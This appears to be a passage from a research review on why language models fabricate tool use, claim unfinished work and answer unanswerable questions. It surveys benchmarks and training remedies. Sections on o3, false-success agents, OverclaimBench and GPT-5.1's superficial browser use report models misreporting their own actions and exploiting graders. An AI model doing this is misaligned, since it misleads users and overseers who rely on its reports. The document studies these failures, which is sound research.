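| Discarded reasoning | The software deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so the model can't look up what it did | Only if a grader scores the model's account and gives nothing for "I can't tell" |
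| Raters who can't check | A rater sees only the reply and prefers one that describes careful work | Only loosely |

Blind guessing explains why the model gave a composite number better than it explains why the model claimed to have used Python. A grader that tests whether the number is prime gives the same score with or without that claim. Imagined tool use resembles the invented lemma in a proof, since an outcome reward reinforces everything in a successful response, including the invented parts.

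The hypothesis about discarded reasoning covers only follow-up questions. When a user asks "How did you get that?", the question may be about text the model no longer has access to. The model then lacks the information, as it would if asked for a stranger's birthday, and the honest reply would be "I can't tell." But o3 first claimed to have used Python in the same turn as it gave the number, before any reasoning had been discarded.

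Raters who can't check a model's past actions do create an incentive to make false claims about them, but it differs from the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe. Their binary grader marks answers correctly but gives "I don't know" the same 0 as an error. A rater without the log gives credit to a false claim. Giving some credit to "I didn't run the code" would narrow the gap in scores, but the false claim could still score higher until the rater can see the log.

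In a blog post, Halstead and Westover make a similar argument about OpenAI's method of training models to follow its written rules. During one stage of reinforcement learning, another model scores each reply without access to the chain of thought. This scoring model has no way to check whether the reply accurately describes how the model worked, so it may reward a description that sounds obedient.

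In a small test, they told models to carry out a factoring program by hand on the number 6,340,427 (1,861 × 3,407), without skipping a step, and then to say whether they had done so. o1-preview, which according to the post never went through that reinforcement learning stage, falsely claimed to have followed the program in 61 of about 150 trials. o1, which did go through it, made the same false claim in 123 of 150.

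The difference is large and in the direction they predicted. But the two models may differ in other training, and the rates the post quotes, 6.7% and 27%, don't match its counts. One part of the argument is also poorly supported. Halstead and Westover expect more false claims when the model has reason to think its answer is right, and they report this pattern for o3-mini. In their counts for the other two models, though, there were slightly fewer false claims when a comment suggested that the number was prime, 12 against 15 for o1-preview and 26 against 30 for o1.

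Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a newsletter post by Nathan Lambert, offers a more mechanical guess, though Lambert had no access to OpenAI's training data. If the training software sometimes rewarded a fake tool call as if it were real and successful, a few such rewards would be enough to teach the model to make fake calls. He adds that this kind of hallucination should be easier to verify than others, since the software that runs the tools can always confirm whether an action took place, and developers could build that check into the reward.

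OpenAI, which knows how it trained o3, attributes the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, according to Smyth and colleagues' summary of the GPT-5 system card. This favors the hypothesis about raters. OpenAI says it reduced the problem by training on tasks that nobody could complete and rewarding the model for admitting failure. That is close to giving credit for abstention, so the grading-incentive account does suggest a useful remedy here, even though the original fault was a grader that couldn't distinguish real work from a good description of it.

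A related behavior was reported in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. According to a passage that Jayjader, a forum commenter, appears to quote from OpenAI, a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, so the model used its browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched the web. The quotation is second-hand, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking does list "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" as a deceptive behavior that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A log would record that the browser ran, so a checker would have to read what the model typed into it to see that it hadn't searched.

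### Playing a human worker

Some of o3's claims are hard to explain as attempts to please a rater. For example, o3 has said that it took a weekend to read some documents after being asked to read them. Nobody would believe this of a program that replies in under a minute, or think better of the reply because of it, but a person who had done the same job might well say it.

On one reading, such claims are role-play. Post-training teaches a model to continue a dialogue in which one character is a helpful assistant. Nearly everything in its training data about diligent helpers describes people, who own laptops, make phone calls and work at weekends. Unless training specifically teaches the model that its character does none of this, such details are a natural way to continue the dialogue.

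The usual objection is that o3 also exploited scoring flaws on programming tasks, sometimes openly. A model that had learned to satisfy a rubric applied by another model would likely write convincing accounts of its own work, and the rubric might also reward human-sounding details.

Role-play alone doesn't easily explain why Transluce found more false claims about running code in the o-series than in GPT-series models, which also learned from text about people and also play an assistant. Human text may explain where the laptop comes from, and the rewards may explain how often the model mentions it. A developer could test this by counting claims that no grader would plausibly reward, such as the weekend of reading, before and after reinforcement learning. If these claims also became more common, the increase would be hard to attribute to raters alone.

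### Tool hallucination after reasoning training

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training a model to reason makes it invent tools. The benchmark has 296 tools and two settings.

- In the *no-tool* setting, the user names a tool and asks the model to use it, but the model has no tools at all.
- In the *distractor* setting, the user asks for something that requires a particular tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

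The model can't complete any of the requests, so the correct response is always to say that the tool is missing. Human reviewers removed questions that a model could partly answer from memory. DeepSeek-R1 then judged the responses, and the hallucination rate is the share it marked as hallucinated in each setting.

The judge is instructed to count a response as a hallucination if it says that the missing tool exists, calls it, tries to create it, or simply answers the question. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agrees to look up a restaurant, falsely reports that it has used the tool, and invents the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville". Because the rate combines these failures, it is a fair measure of how often a model fails to abstain, but not of how often it claims an action it never took.

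Yin and colleagues first used an outcome reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and use tools on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks. Its score on those tasks rose, and so did its hallucination rate in both settings. They then trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that involve no tools, and both hallucination rates also rose during training. So practice at calling tools can't explain the whole increase.

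This finding fits the grading-incentive account. An outcome reward on maths problems gives no credit for "I don't know", and the resulting habit of guessing seems to have spread to questions where guessing gets no credit. But training on maths problems also teaches a model to write long chains of thought, and either change could be responsible.

### One reward and two results

To separate the two, Yin and colleagues trained the model on SynTool in two ways, with the same data, reward function and training settings. One version called its tools directly, and the other had to write out its thinking first. In the table, "reward" is the model's average score on SynTool's validation tasks.

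| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool | Distractor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training raised the no-tool rate by 6.6 percentage points without the thinking step and by 55.4 points with it. Both runs used the same reward function, so the reward alone can't explain the gap. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase.

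But the thinking model also improved far more during training, with its reward rising by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the direct model. Perhaps any model that became that good at SynTool would hallucinate as much, and thinking was just the way to become good at it. The thinking model's no-tool rate rose by about 24 points for each 0.1 of extra reward, compared with about 11 points for the direct model, so adjusting for reward narrows the gap but doesn't close it. This adjustment assumes that the no-tool rate rises in proportion to reward, which it may not. A better comparison would use the thinking model at the point in its training when its reward matched the direct model's 0.28.

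Every SynTool task comes with the tools needed to solve it, so neither model trained on a case where it should have said that a tool was missing. Thinking may have amplified a habit that the tasks and the reward encouraged. The experiment held the reward fixed, so it can't measure how much of the 90.2% is due to the reward. Measuring that would require retraining the thinking model with missing-tool tasks and credit for abstaining.

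General forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The thinking model's scores on two instruction-following tests fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4, and its score on an independent tool-calling test improved.

The ablation used one 7-billion-parameter model, but Yin and colleagues also compared released models with up to a trillion parameters. For the two Qwen3 models whose thinking can be switched on and off, the columns show the same model in both modes. The other rows compare an ordinary model with a related reasoning model.

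| Model | No tool, ordinary → reasoning | Distractor, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B (switch) | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (switch) | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| DeepSeek, 671B | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1T | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The effect always goes in the same direction, which is the best evidence that it isn't peculiar to one small model. Its size varies a lot. Llama was already at 99.7% in the distractor setting, so its rate could barely rise. Among the largest models, the no-tool rates are low with or without reasoning, and the rise for Kimi K2 is about ten responses out of 296.

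Models whose thinking can be switched on and off help separate the effect of thinking from the effect of the training that taught it. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's no-tool rate by about four responses out of 296, so the jump to 90.2% in the ablation probably comes more from training with a thinking step than from thinking while answering. Qwen3-8B's rate rose much more in the distractor setting, but there Yin and colleagues use different instructions for reasoning models, telling them to think first and then call functions if needed, so part of the increase may come from the wording.

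They also looked for a cause inside the model. After maths training, its internal representations of maths problems stayed close to those of the original model, with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions about tools, similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They take this as a sign that reasoning training disturbs how a model represents tool questions. When they trained on SynTool instead, representations of tool questions and maths problems drifted by similar amounts, with similarity falling to about 0.87 in the early layers. Yet this was the model whose no-tool rate reached 90.2%, so the amount of drift is at best a loose guide to how much a model will hallucinate.

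### What the remedy cost

Telling the thinking model not to use tools that it hadn't been given barely helped. Its no-tool rate went from 90.2% to 87.5%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) worked better. It trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. When the tool was missing, the preferred response stated that the tool was unavailable and the rejected one contained a made-up result. When the tool was available, the preferred response used it and the rejected one was a refusal, so that the model wouldn't learn to do nothing.

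| Thinking model | No tool | Distractor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO removed 38% of the hallucinations in the no-tool setting and 29% in the distractor setting, but the model also lost nearly half of the reward it had gained from reasoning training. After DPO, it was still better at the tasks than the model that had never learned to think first, but it also hallucinated more.

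These percentages don't measure the share of hallucination that grading explains, because DPO adds a stage of training instead of changing the grading in the original one. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but one instruction and one DPO run are not enough to establish that. The trade-off might be milder if developers mixed missing-tool tasks into reinforcement learning from the start, as OpenAI says it did with impossible tasks.

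### Claims of finished work in 2026

By 2026, researchers had moved on to longer tasks, in which an agent takes dozens of actions and then writes a report that the user may read instead of checking the work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 recorded customer-service conversations from eight model families. The agents had to perform tasks such as changing bookings and issuing refunds, and a program checked the final state of the database against the correct one. Advani uses the term *false success* for cases where the agent says it has completed an action but the database shows otherwise, such as when an airline agent announces a $686 refund that doesn't exist.

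The agents failed 1,730 tasks. False successes made up 36% of these failures and about 6% of all the conversations. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to infer in its chain of thought that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. Reasoning therefore doesn't prevent false success, though one model isn't enough evidence that reasoning causes it.

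The share of false successes also varied by type of task. They made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was fixed. An agent may be less likely to claim a repair when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. Advani cautions that telecom was the only setting with this kind of check and may differ in other ways.

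Advani then gave the conversations to language models acting as judges, which is also how developers grade many tasks that have no answer key. Although the judges could see the tool calls, even the best one ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages swayed the judges, and they rated honest admissions of failure as worse than false claims of success.

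If such a judge's scores were used in training, they would reward an agent more for a false claim than for a true one. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected the same pressure, but the judges here had the record. Giving a grader the log may not be enough unless it has to compare the log with the claim. In the missing handbook case, a language model did detect that the email had no attachment, but it was checking a specific requirement.

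Smyth and colleagues studied work that was tedious but possible. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks agents to review between 100 and 519 files, for example to decide whether payment software is ready for release. Each set of files is small enough for the models to take in at once. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. Agents also had to say how they had scoped their review. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, mostly in software supplied by the models' developers.

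In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The table shows what the agents then reported, as shares of these incomplete runs.

| Model | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| All twelve models | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

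Smyth and colleagues add the last two columns together and call 80.4% of the incomplete runs misleading. Only the last column contains invented actions, since an agent that doesn't mention a gap has made no false statement about it. Grok 4.6 has the lowest rate of false claims in the study, but it does worse than Claude Opus 5 on the combined measure.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

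These rates come from five scenarios that Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. The rates don't estimate how often it happens in everyday use. But nothing in the tasks was broken or impossible, and the prompts didn't pressure the agents to hide anything. Another language model classified the agents' reports.

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. Graders may have rewarded convincing summaries, so that an agent scored lower for saying "I read 60 of the 100 files" than for falsely claiming to have read them all. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agents always did the work they reported. In that case, graders would not have rewarded false claims, but training would never have taught the models to distinguish doing the work from saying they had done it. Better treatment of abstention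 would help with the first problem. The second would require harder training tasks, on which agents sometimes fall short and have to say so.

The three GPT-5.6 models in the study were released after OpenAI began rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but they still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Nobody has tested the same models without this training, so the result doesn't prove that the training failed. Its effect may not carry over from impossible tasks to tasks that are possible but long.

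A remedy can also appear to make an agent's reports more honest when the agent is only completing more of the work. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to hand parts of the review to subagents, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31% because the agents left fewer gaps. But the agents were less likely to admit the gaps that remained, and the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

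## Confident answers to unanswerable problems

A model may say that a coach ride will take 50 minutes when the question never says where the coach leaves from. An agent's false report can be checked against a log, but here there is no log and no correct answer to compare with the model's. The error can be detected only by noticing that the question leaves out the departure point.

### Six kinds of unanswerable problem

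Problems can lack a correct definite answer for several reasons, and in some cases a guess could still turn out to be right.

| Kind | Example from the school trip | Could a definite answer be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "How long will the coach ride take?", with no starting point | No |
| False premise | "Why did Eiffel build his tower in Lyon?" | No |
| Unknown answer | "How many pigeons landed on the tower in 1900?" | Nobody could tell |
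| Outdated information | "What does a ticket cost today?", after a price rise the model never saw | Yes |
| Unclear intent | "What is the best time to go?", meaning either the hour or the season | Yes, if the model guesses what the teacher meant |
| Impossible request | "Make a timetable in which all 17 pupils go up first, one at a time" | No |

Outdated information fits the definition least well, because the ticket has a price today and a model without web access might guess it correctly. A binary grader who knew the price would reward guessing, as with an obscure birthday.

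If a problem has a false premise, lacks a necessary fact or requires something impossible, no definite answer can be correct. A competent grader therefore gives no credit for a guess, and Observation 1 doesn't apply. Training on such problems wouldn't teach a model to guess, and might teach it to ask for missing facts.

Unless the answer key is wrong or the judge is lenient, binary grading can cause confident answers to unanswerable problems only through habits the model learned on answerable ones. A model trained on thousands of solvable maths problems has never been rewarded for doubting that a problem can be solved, so it may not doubt unsolvable ones either, though only experiments can show whether this happens.

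### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions. Five of its six categories match the first five rows of the table. The sixth is subjective questions, whose answers depend on personal viewpoint. It has no separate category for impossible requests.

Most of the datasets already existed, but Kirichenko and colleagues made three new ones from well-known maths and science tests (GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU). They copied problems that give context before the final question, then deleted everything before the question. The teacher's ticket problem would become "What will the tickets cost in total?" They also included UMWP, a set of maths word problems that other researchers had edited to make them unanswerable.

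A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response abstained. Responses counted as abstaining if they admitted ignorance, added a caveat or pointed out the flaw in the question. The judge was 88% accurate on a human-labeled sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. If its error rate is the same for every model, real differences between models will look smaller than they are. If it misses more abstentions in reasoning models' responses, the comparison is unfair to those models.

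The main score is how often a model abstained when it should have. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The best-known result comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built on, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on maths and science, where s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly. They often made up the missing context and then solved the resulting problem.

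Kirichenko and colleagues also limited s1.1's reasoning to budgets ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with larger budgets, while abstention stayed flat on the GSM8K questions and fell on UMWP. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards bias models toward confident, definite answers. But s1.1 had the same parameters at every budget, so a difference in rewards can't explain why it abstained less on UMWP when it reasoned for longer. A longer chain may simply give a model more chances to fill in information missing from the question.

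Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when a system prompt (standing instructions read before the question) described when to abstain, and unnecessary abstentions did not increase much. So the models could already abstain on some questions they had been answering. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt would fix a deeper inability to reason about uncertainty.

### Which stage of training lowers abstention

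Developers made both reasoning models mainly by imitation, so outcome rewards may not have caused the 24% drop directly. The DeepSeek model was distilled, meaning that it learned to copy text written by a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The developers of s1.1 fine-tuned it on about a thousand worked examples of reasoning. Imitation may have passed on a habit of giving definite answers that DeepSeek-R1 had acquired from its own outcome rewards. Or the models may have learned the habit because the examples ended in definite answers.

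The Tülu 3 models give better evidence about rewards because their developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies, then DPO, then RLVR on maths problems and instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues tested each copy and found that abstention fell after RLVR.

This compares the same model before and after one stage, so it comes much closer to isolating the effect of the reward than the 24% figure does. But the RLVR stage also used different training problems, and no parallel run rewarded abstaining.

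Abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply much earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when nobody was scoring the model's own attempts. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too few such questions. On most other kinds of question, abstention improved during the first two stages. So training examples seem to teach models either to abstain or to answer regardless, depending on whether the examples include abstention. *TruthRL* reported a similar result for factual questions, where training on definite reference answers produced even more errors than training with a binary reward.

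The Tülu results therefore support the same broad version of the grading-incentive account, in which scoring is only one of the ways training can discourage models from abstaining.

### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested more directly whether a habit learned on solvable problems carries over. They trained four small models with a binary outcome reward on about 40,000 competition maths problems. With every question, they instructed the model to write "I don't know" in a box if it didn't know the answer.

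Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in a sample from UMWP before this training and 8% afterward. Refusals also fell in the other models and on two other sets of unanswerable questions. Song and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax. The drop from 30% to 8% is 73%, so their headline figure of more than 80% must come from other cases.

None of the training problems in this run was deliberately unanswerable, so the change must have carried over from ordinary problems. This is the clearest evidence for the habit explanation, but it doesn't show which feature of the training mattered, because Song and colleagues didn't also train models on the same problems with a penalty for wrong answers.

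Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already answered 70% of the unanswerable problems before this training and answered 92% afterward, so the training added only about a quarter of the final error rate. Earlier post-training may have contributed to the 70%. Binary training had a similarly modest effect on factual errors in *TruthRL*.

The measure also counts only a boxed "I don't know" as a refusal, so a model that wrote "there is no unique solution" would be counted as hallucinating. Some of the drop in refusals could come from a change in wording.

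In a second set of runs, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. OpenAI's o3-mini made these versions with edits such as deleting a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of the edits correct. The table compares training on ordinary problems alone with training on the mixture. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live.

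| Model | Refused UMWP | Refused SelfAware | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrong responses on UMWP fell from 92% to 15%, a relative reduction of 84%. This figure measures how many errors direct practice at abstaining can prevent. It isn't the share explained by grading, as defined earlier, because the two runs used different training problems. In both runs, "I don't know" still scored 0 on ordinary problems, the same as an error.

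Song and colleagues interpret the SelfAware results as a sign that models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But a model that refused every question outside maths would also score close to 99%. Answerable factual questions would distinguish between these explanations, but all five of the study's accuracy tests are in maths.

### Why a few unanswerable problems go a long way

The size of the effect makes sense given the reward. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and let p be its chance of solving the problem if there is an answer. Answering earns an expected (1 − u) × p, and abstaining earns u. Abstaining is therefore the better choice when

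p < u / (1 − u).

If the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart at all, u is just the share of unanswerable problems in training.

| Unanswerable share of training | Abstain if the chance of solving the problem is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

If half the problems are unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell which ones have answers would do best by never answering. A model that can partly tell does better, but it will still give up on some hard problems that have answers. Unanswerable problems therefore act partly like a penalty for guessing, although the reward for ordinary problems hasn't changed.

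The results roughly follow this pattern. When unanswerable problems made up 1% of training, Qwen2.5-7B's average refusal rate was below 20%. It was about 80% with a 10% share and 95% with a 30% or 50% share. Average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems in training to 45% with a 50% share. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed until the share reached 30%, which the formula alone doesn't explain. Perhaps it had almost never written "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had few such answers to reward.

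### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may answer an unanswerable problem because it misses the flaw, or because it notices the flaw and answers anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the second often happens. They gave five open reasoning models problems from Song and colleagues' dataset and told them to add no assumptions and to say "I don't know" if information was missing.

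The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. Others reasoned in circles until they ran out of tokens, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information. Liu and colleagues call this looping *cognitive fixation*.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed chains at various points and prompted the model to answer immediately. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model correctly abstained at one of these points. It also did so in a notable share of the cases that had ended in an invented answer, especially with larger models. But a model interrupted early might abstain because it hasn't finished reasoning, so the test needs a comparison with answerable problems interrupted in the same way.

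They also asked the models at each point to explain why the question was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. This shows that the models could find the flaw once they were told there was one.

In a third test, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a problem was answerable. The probe's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. The internal activity therefore contained information about answerability, though the probe may have been picking up remarks about missing facts that the model had already written in its reasoning.

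"Err knowingly" slightly overstates these results. When interrupted, the models were less confident in "I don't know" and chose it less often in the failed cases than in the cases where they later abstained. Some doubt seems to have been present, but it was too weak to determine the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also found reasoning chains that expressed uncertainty and then ended in a definite answer.

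If the model already has an internal signal of doubt, a developer might be able to act on it without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues monitored this signal and steered the model toward abstaining when it suggested a flaw. They compared this with Dynasor-CoT, an existing method that stops the reasoning once the model's interim answers agree.

| Model | Abstained: unchanged / stopped early / steered | Correct on answerable: unchanged / stopped early / steered |
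|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% / 36% / 61% | 62% / 55% / 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% / 56% / 74% | 70% / 63% / 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% / 66% / 78% | 67% / 63% / 65% |

Steering worked better, but early stopping alone more than doubled abstention in the two distilled models. Some of the failure therefore happens late in the chain, when continued reasoning leads a model to answer instead of abstaining. Models could learn this behavior from outcome rewards or from imitating long solutions that always succeed.

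### Rewarding a useful abstention

"I don't know" doesn't help the teacher much if all she forgot was the address. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain and say what was missing. The model first learned to imitate 4,600 worked examples, including abstentions, and then went through reinforcement learning on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable problems. The rewards were as follows, with an extra point for following the required format.

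| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Any other definite answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without identifying what is missing | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", and correctly says what is missing | −1 | 1 |

Another language model checked the explanation against a reference. On answerable problems, this reward penalizes abstention more than binary grading does, because "I don't know" scores worse than an error. Kalai and colleagues recommend scoring errors worse than "I don't know". Yet refusals of unanswerable problems rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, so a model can learn to abstain on unanswerable problems even when training penalizes it for abstaining on answerable ones.

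| Version | Correct on answerable | "I don't know" on answerable | Refused unanswerable | Refused and identified the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained with no penalty for wrongly abstaining | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

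Before training, the model answered "I don't know" to answerable problems twice as often as to unanswerable ones. It probably gave this answer when a problem was hard for it, or in no consistent pattern, so its refusals were not evidence that it could detect a missing fact.

Training without unanswerable problems nearly eliminated both kinds of abstention. This resembles the hallucination tax, but the reward here penalized abstention outright, so the result doesn't show what would happen under ordinary binary grading.

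Liang and colleagues say that their gains don't come at the expense of answerable problems, but this is true only in comparison with the untrained model, which got fewer of them right. The version trained without unanswerable problems got 67.5% right, about ten points more than Abstain-R1. Another version was trained without the penalty for wrongly abstaining, so "I don't know" scored the usual 0 on answerable problems. It refused the most unanswerable problems but also gave up on more than a third of the answerable ones, as expected from the formula above.

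Some of the improvement didn't require training. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's refusals from 9.4% to 59.2%. The starting figure may have been low partly because the model had no example of the expected form of reply. But the same examples left refusals almost unchanged at about 46% in a 7-billion-parameter model, while its share of refusals with a correct explanation rose sharply.

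Liang and colleagues also tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. R1, which was trained with outcome rewards, refused 52.2% of the unanswerable problems, while V3 refused 58.4%. The direction of the gap fits the habit explanation, though these are finished models that also differ in other ways.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

If models notice a flaw in a problem early but dismiss it as they keep reasoning, training them to stop sooner might help. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues tested this idea in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026). They found that models typically identified missing information within the first quarter of the reasoning chain and then continued reasoning.

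Their reward, SURE, is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where n is the number of sentences in the chain and k is the first sentence that identifies missing information. An abstention counts as right on an unanswerable problem. Suppose a model notices the missing starting point in sentence 10. If it abstains after 40 sentences, it earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it abstains after 12, it earns about 0.92.

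Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models with this reward on a mix of problems, about 60% of which were unanswerable. They also trained the models with two simpler rewards, one for accuracy alone and one for accuracy with a length penalty. The table shows average chain lengths on unanswerable problems and the change in accuracy on answerable ones.

| Reward | Average chain, unanswerable problems | Change in accuracy, answerable problems |
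|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 tokens | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 tokens | −2 points |
| Accuracy with a length penalty | 243 tokens | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 tokens | −3 points |

All three rewards improved abstention. The accuracy-only reward hardly shortened the chains, so shorter reasoning can't be necessary for the improvement. Abstention probably rose mainly because all three runs included many unanswerable problems and gave credit for abstaining on them. SURE's advantage is that it also uses much less computation while losing little accuracy.

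The accuracy-only reward is an outcome reward, so its success shows that outcome rewards don't inevitably discourage abstention. The effect depends on whether the training problems include some where abstaining is the right outcome.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering. They attribute this difference to reasoning training. But part of it could come from improved answering, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning.

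They also gave similar problems to people and analyzed the responses of 83 participants. People recognized unanswerable problems more often than the reasoning models abstained on them, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. When people did answer, they sometimes relied on their own circumstances. For example, they might name their own country's prime minister when asked who the prime minister is. Models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as how many students a campus usually has, and calculate from that.

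### Asking for impossible code

None of these remedies changes only how a model is graded on answerable problems during training, so the prediction that this would also reduce errors on unanswerable ones remains untested. Judging from impossible coding requests, the change might work better for some problems than for others.

*Refusing the Impossible*, also from September 2026, contains 270 impossible requests and 91 similar ones that a programmer could fulfil. Some of the impossible requests contradict a theorem, such as counting exactly how many distinct items are in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a software package that nobody has published. A language model judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of a sample.

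Across 17 open models, 54% of responses to the impossible requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. In most of the rest, the models replied sensibly and had no need to refuse, for example when they corrected a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 fulfillable requests, so they had plenty of room to refuse more often.

The kind of request made a large difference.

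| Model size | Hallucinated on theoretical impossibilities | Hallucinated on plausible but nonexistent packages and features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

A model can work out that a request contradicts a theorem, but it can't determine by reasoning whether a package exists. When asked about a nonexistent package called `dotenv-vault-lite`, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real, including the largest, which invented installation instructions and a security tip. Overall, the models hallucinated in 94% of responses to requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages, compared with 14% when the request misspelled a real package's name. Because the same models produced both figures, a general habit of answering can't explain the difference, which also depends on whether the models recognize that something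 is wrong.

Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as examples for internal documentation, but on 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. Each style contained different requests, but adjusting for the type of request did not change the order of the styles by hallucination rate.

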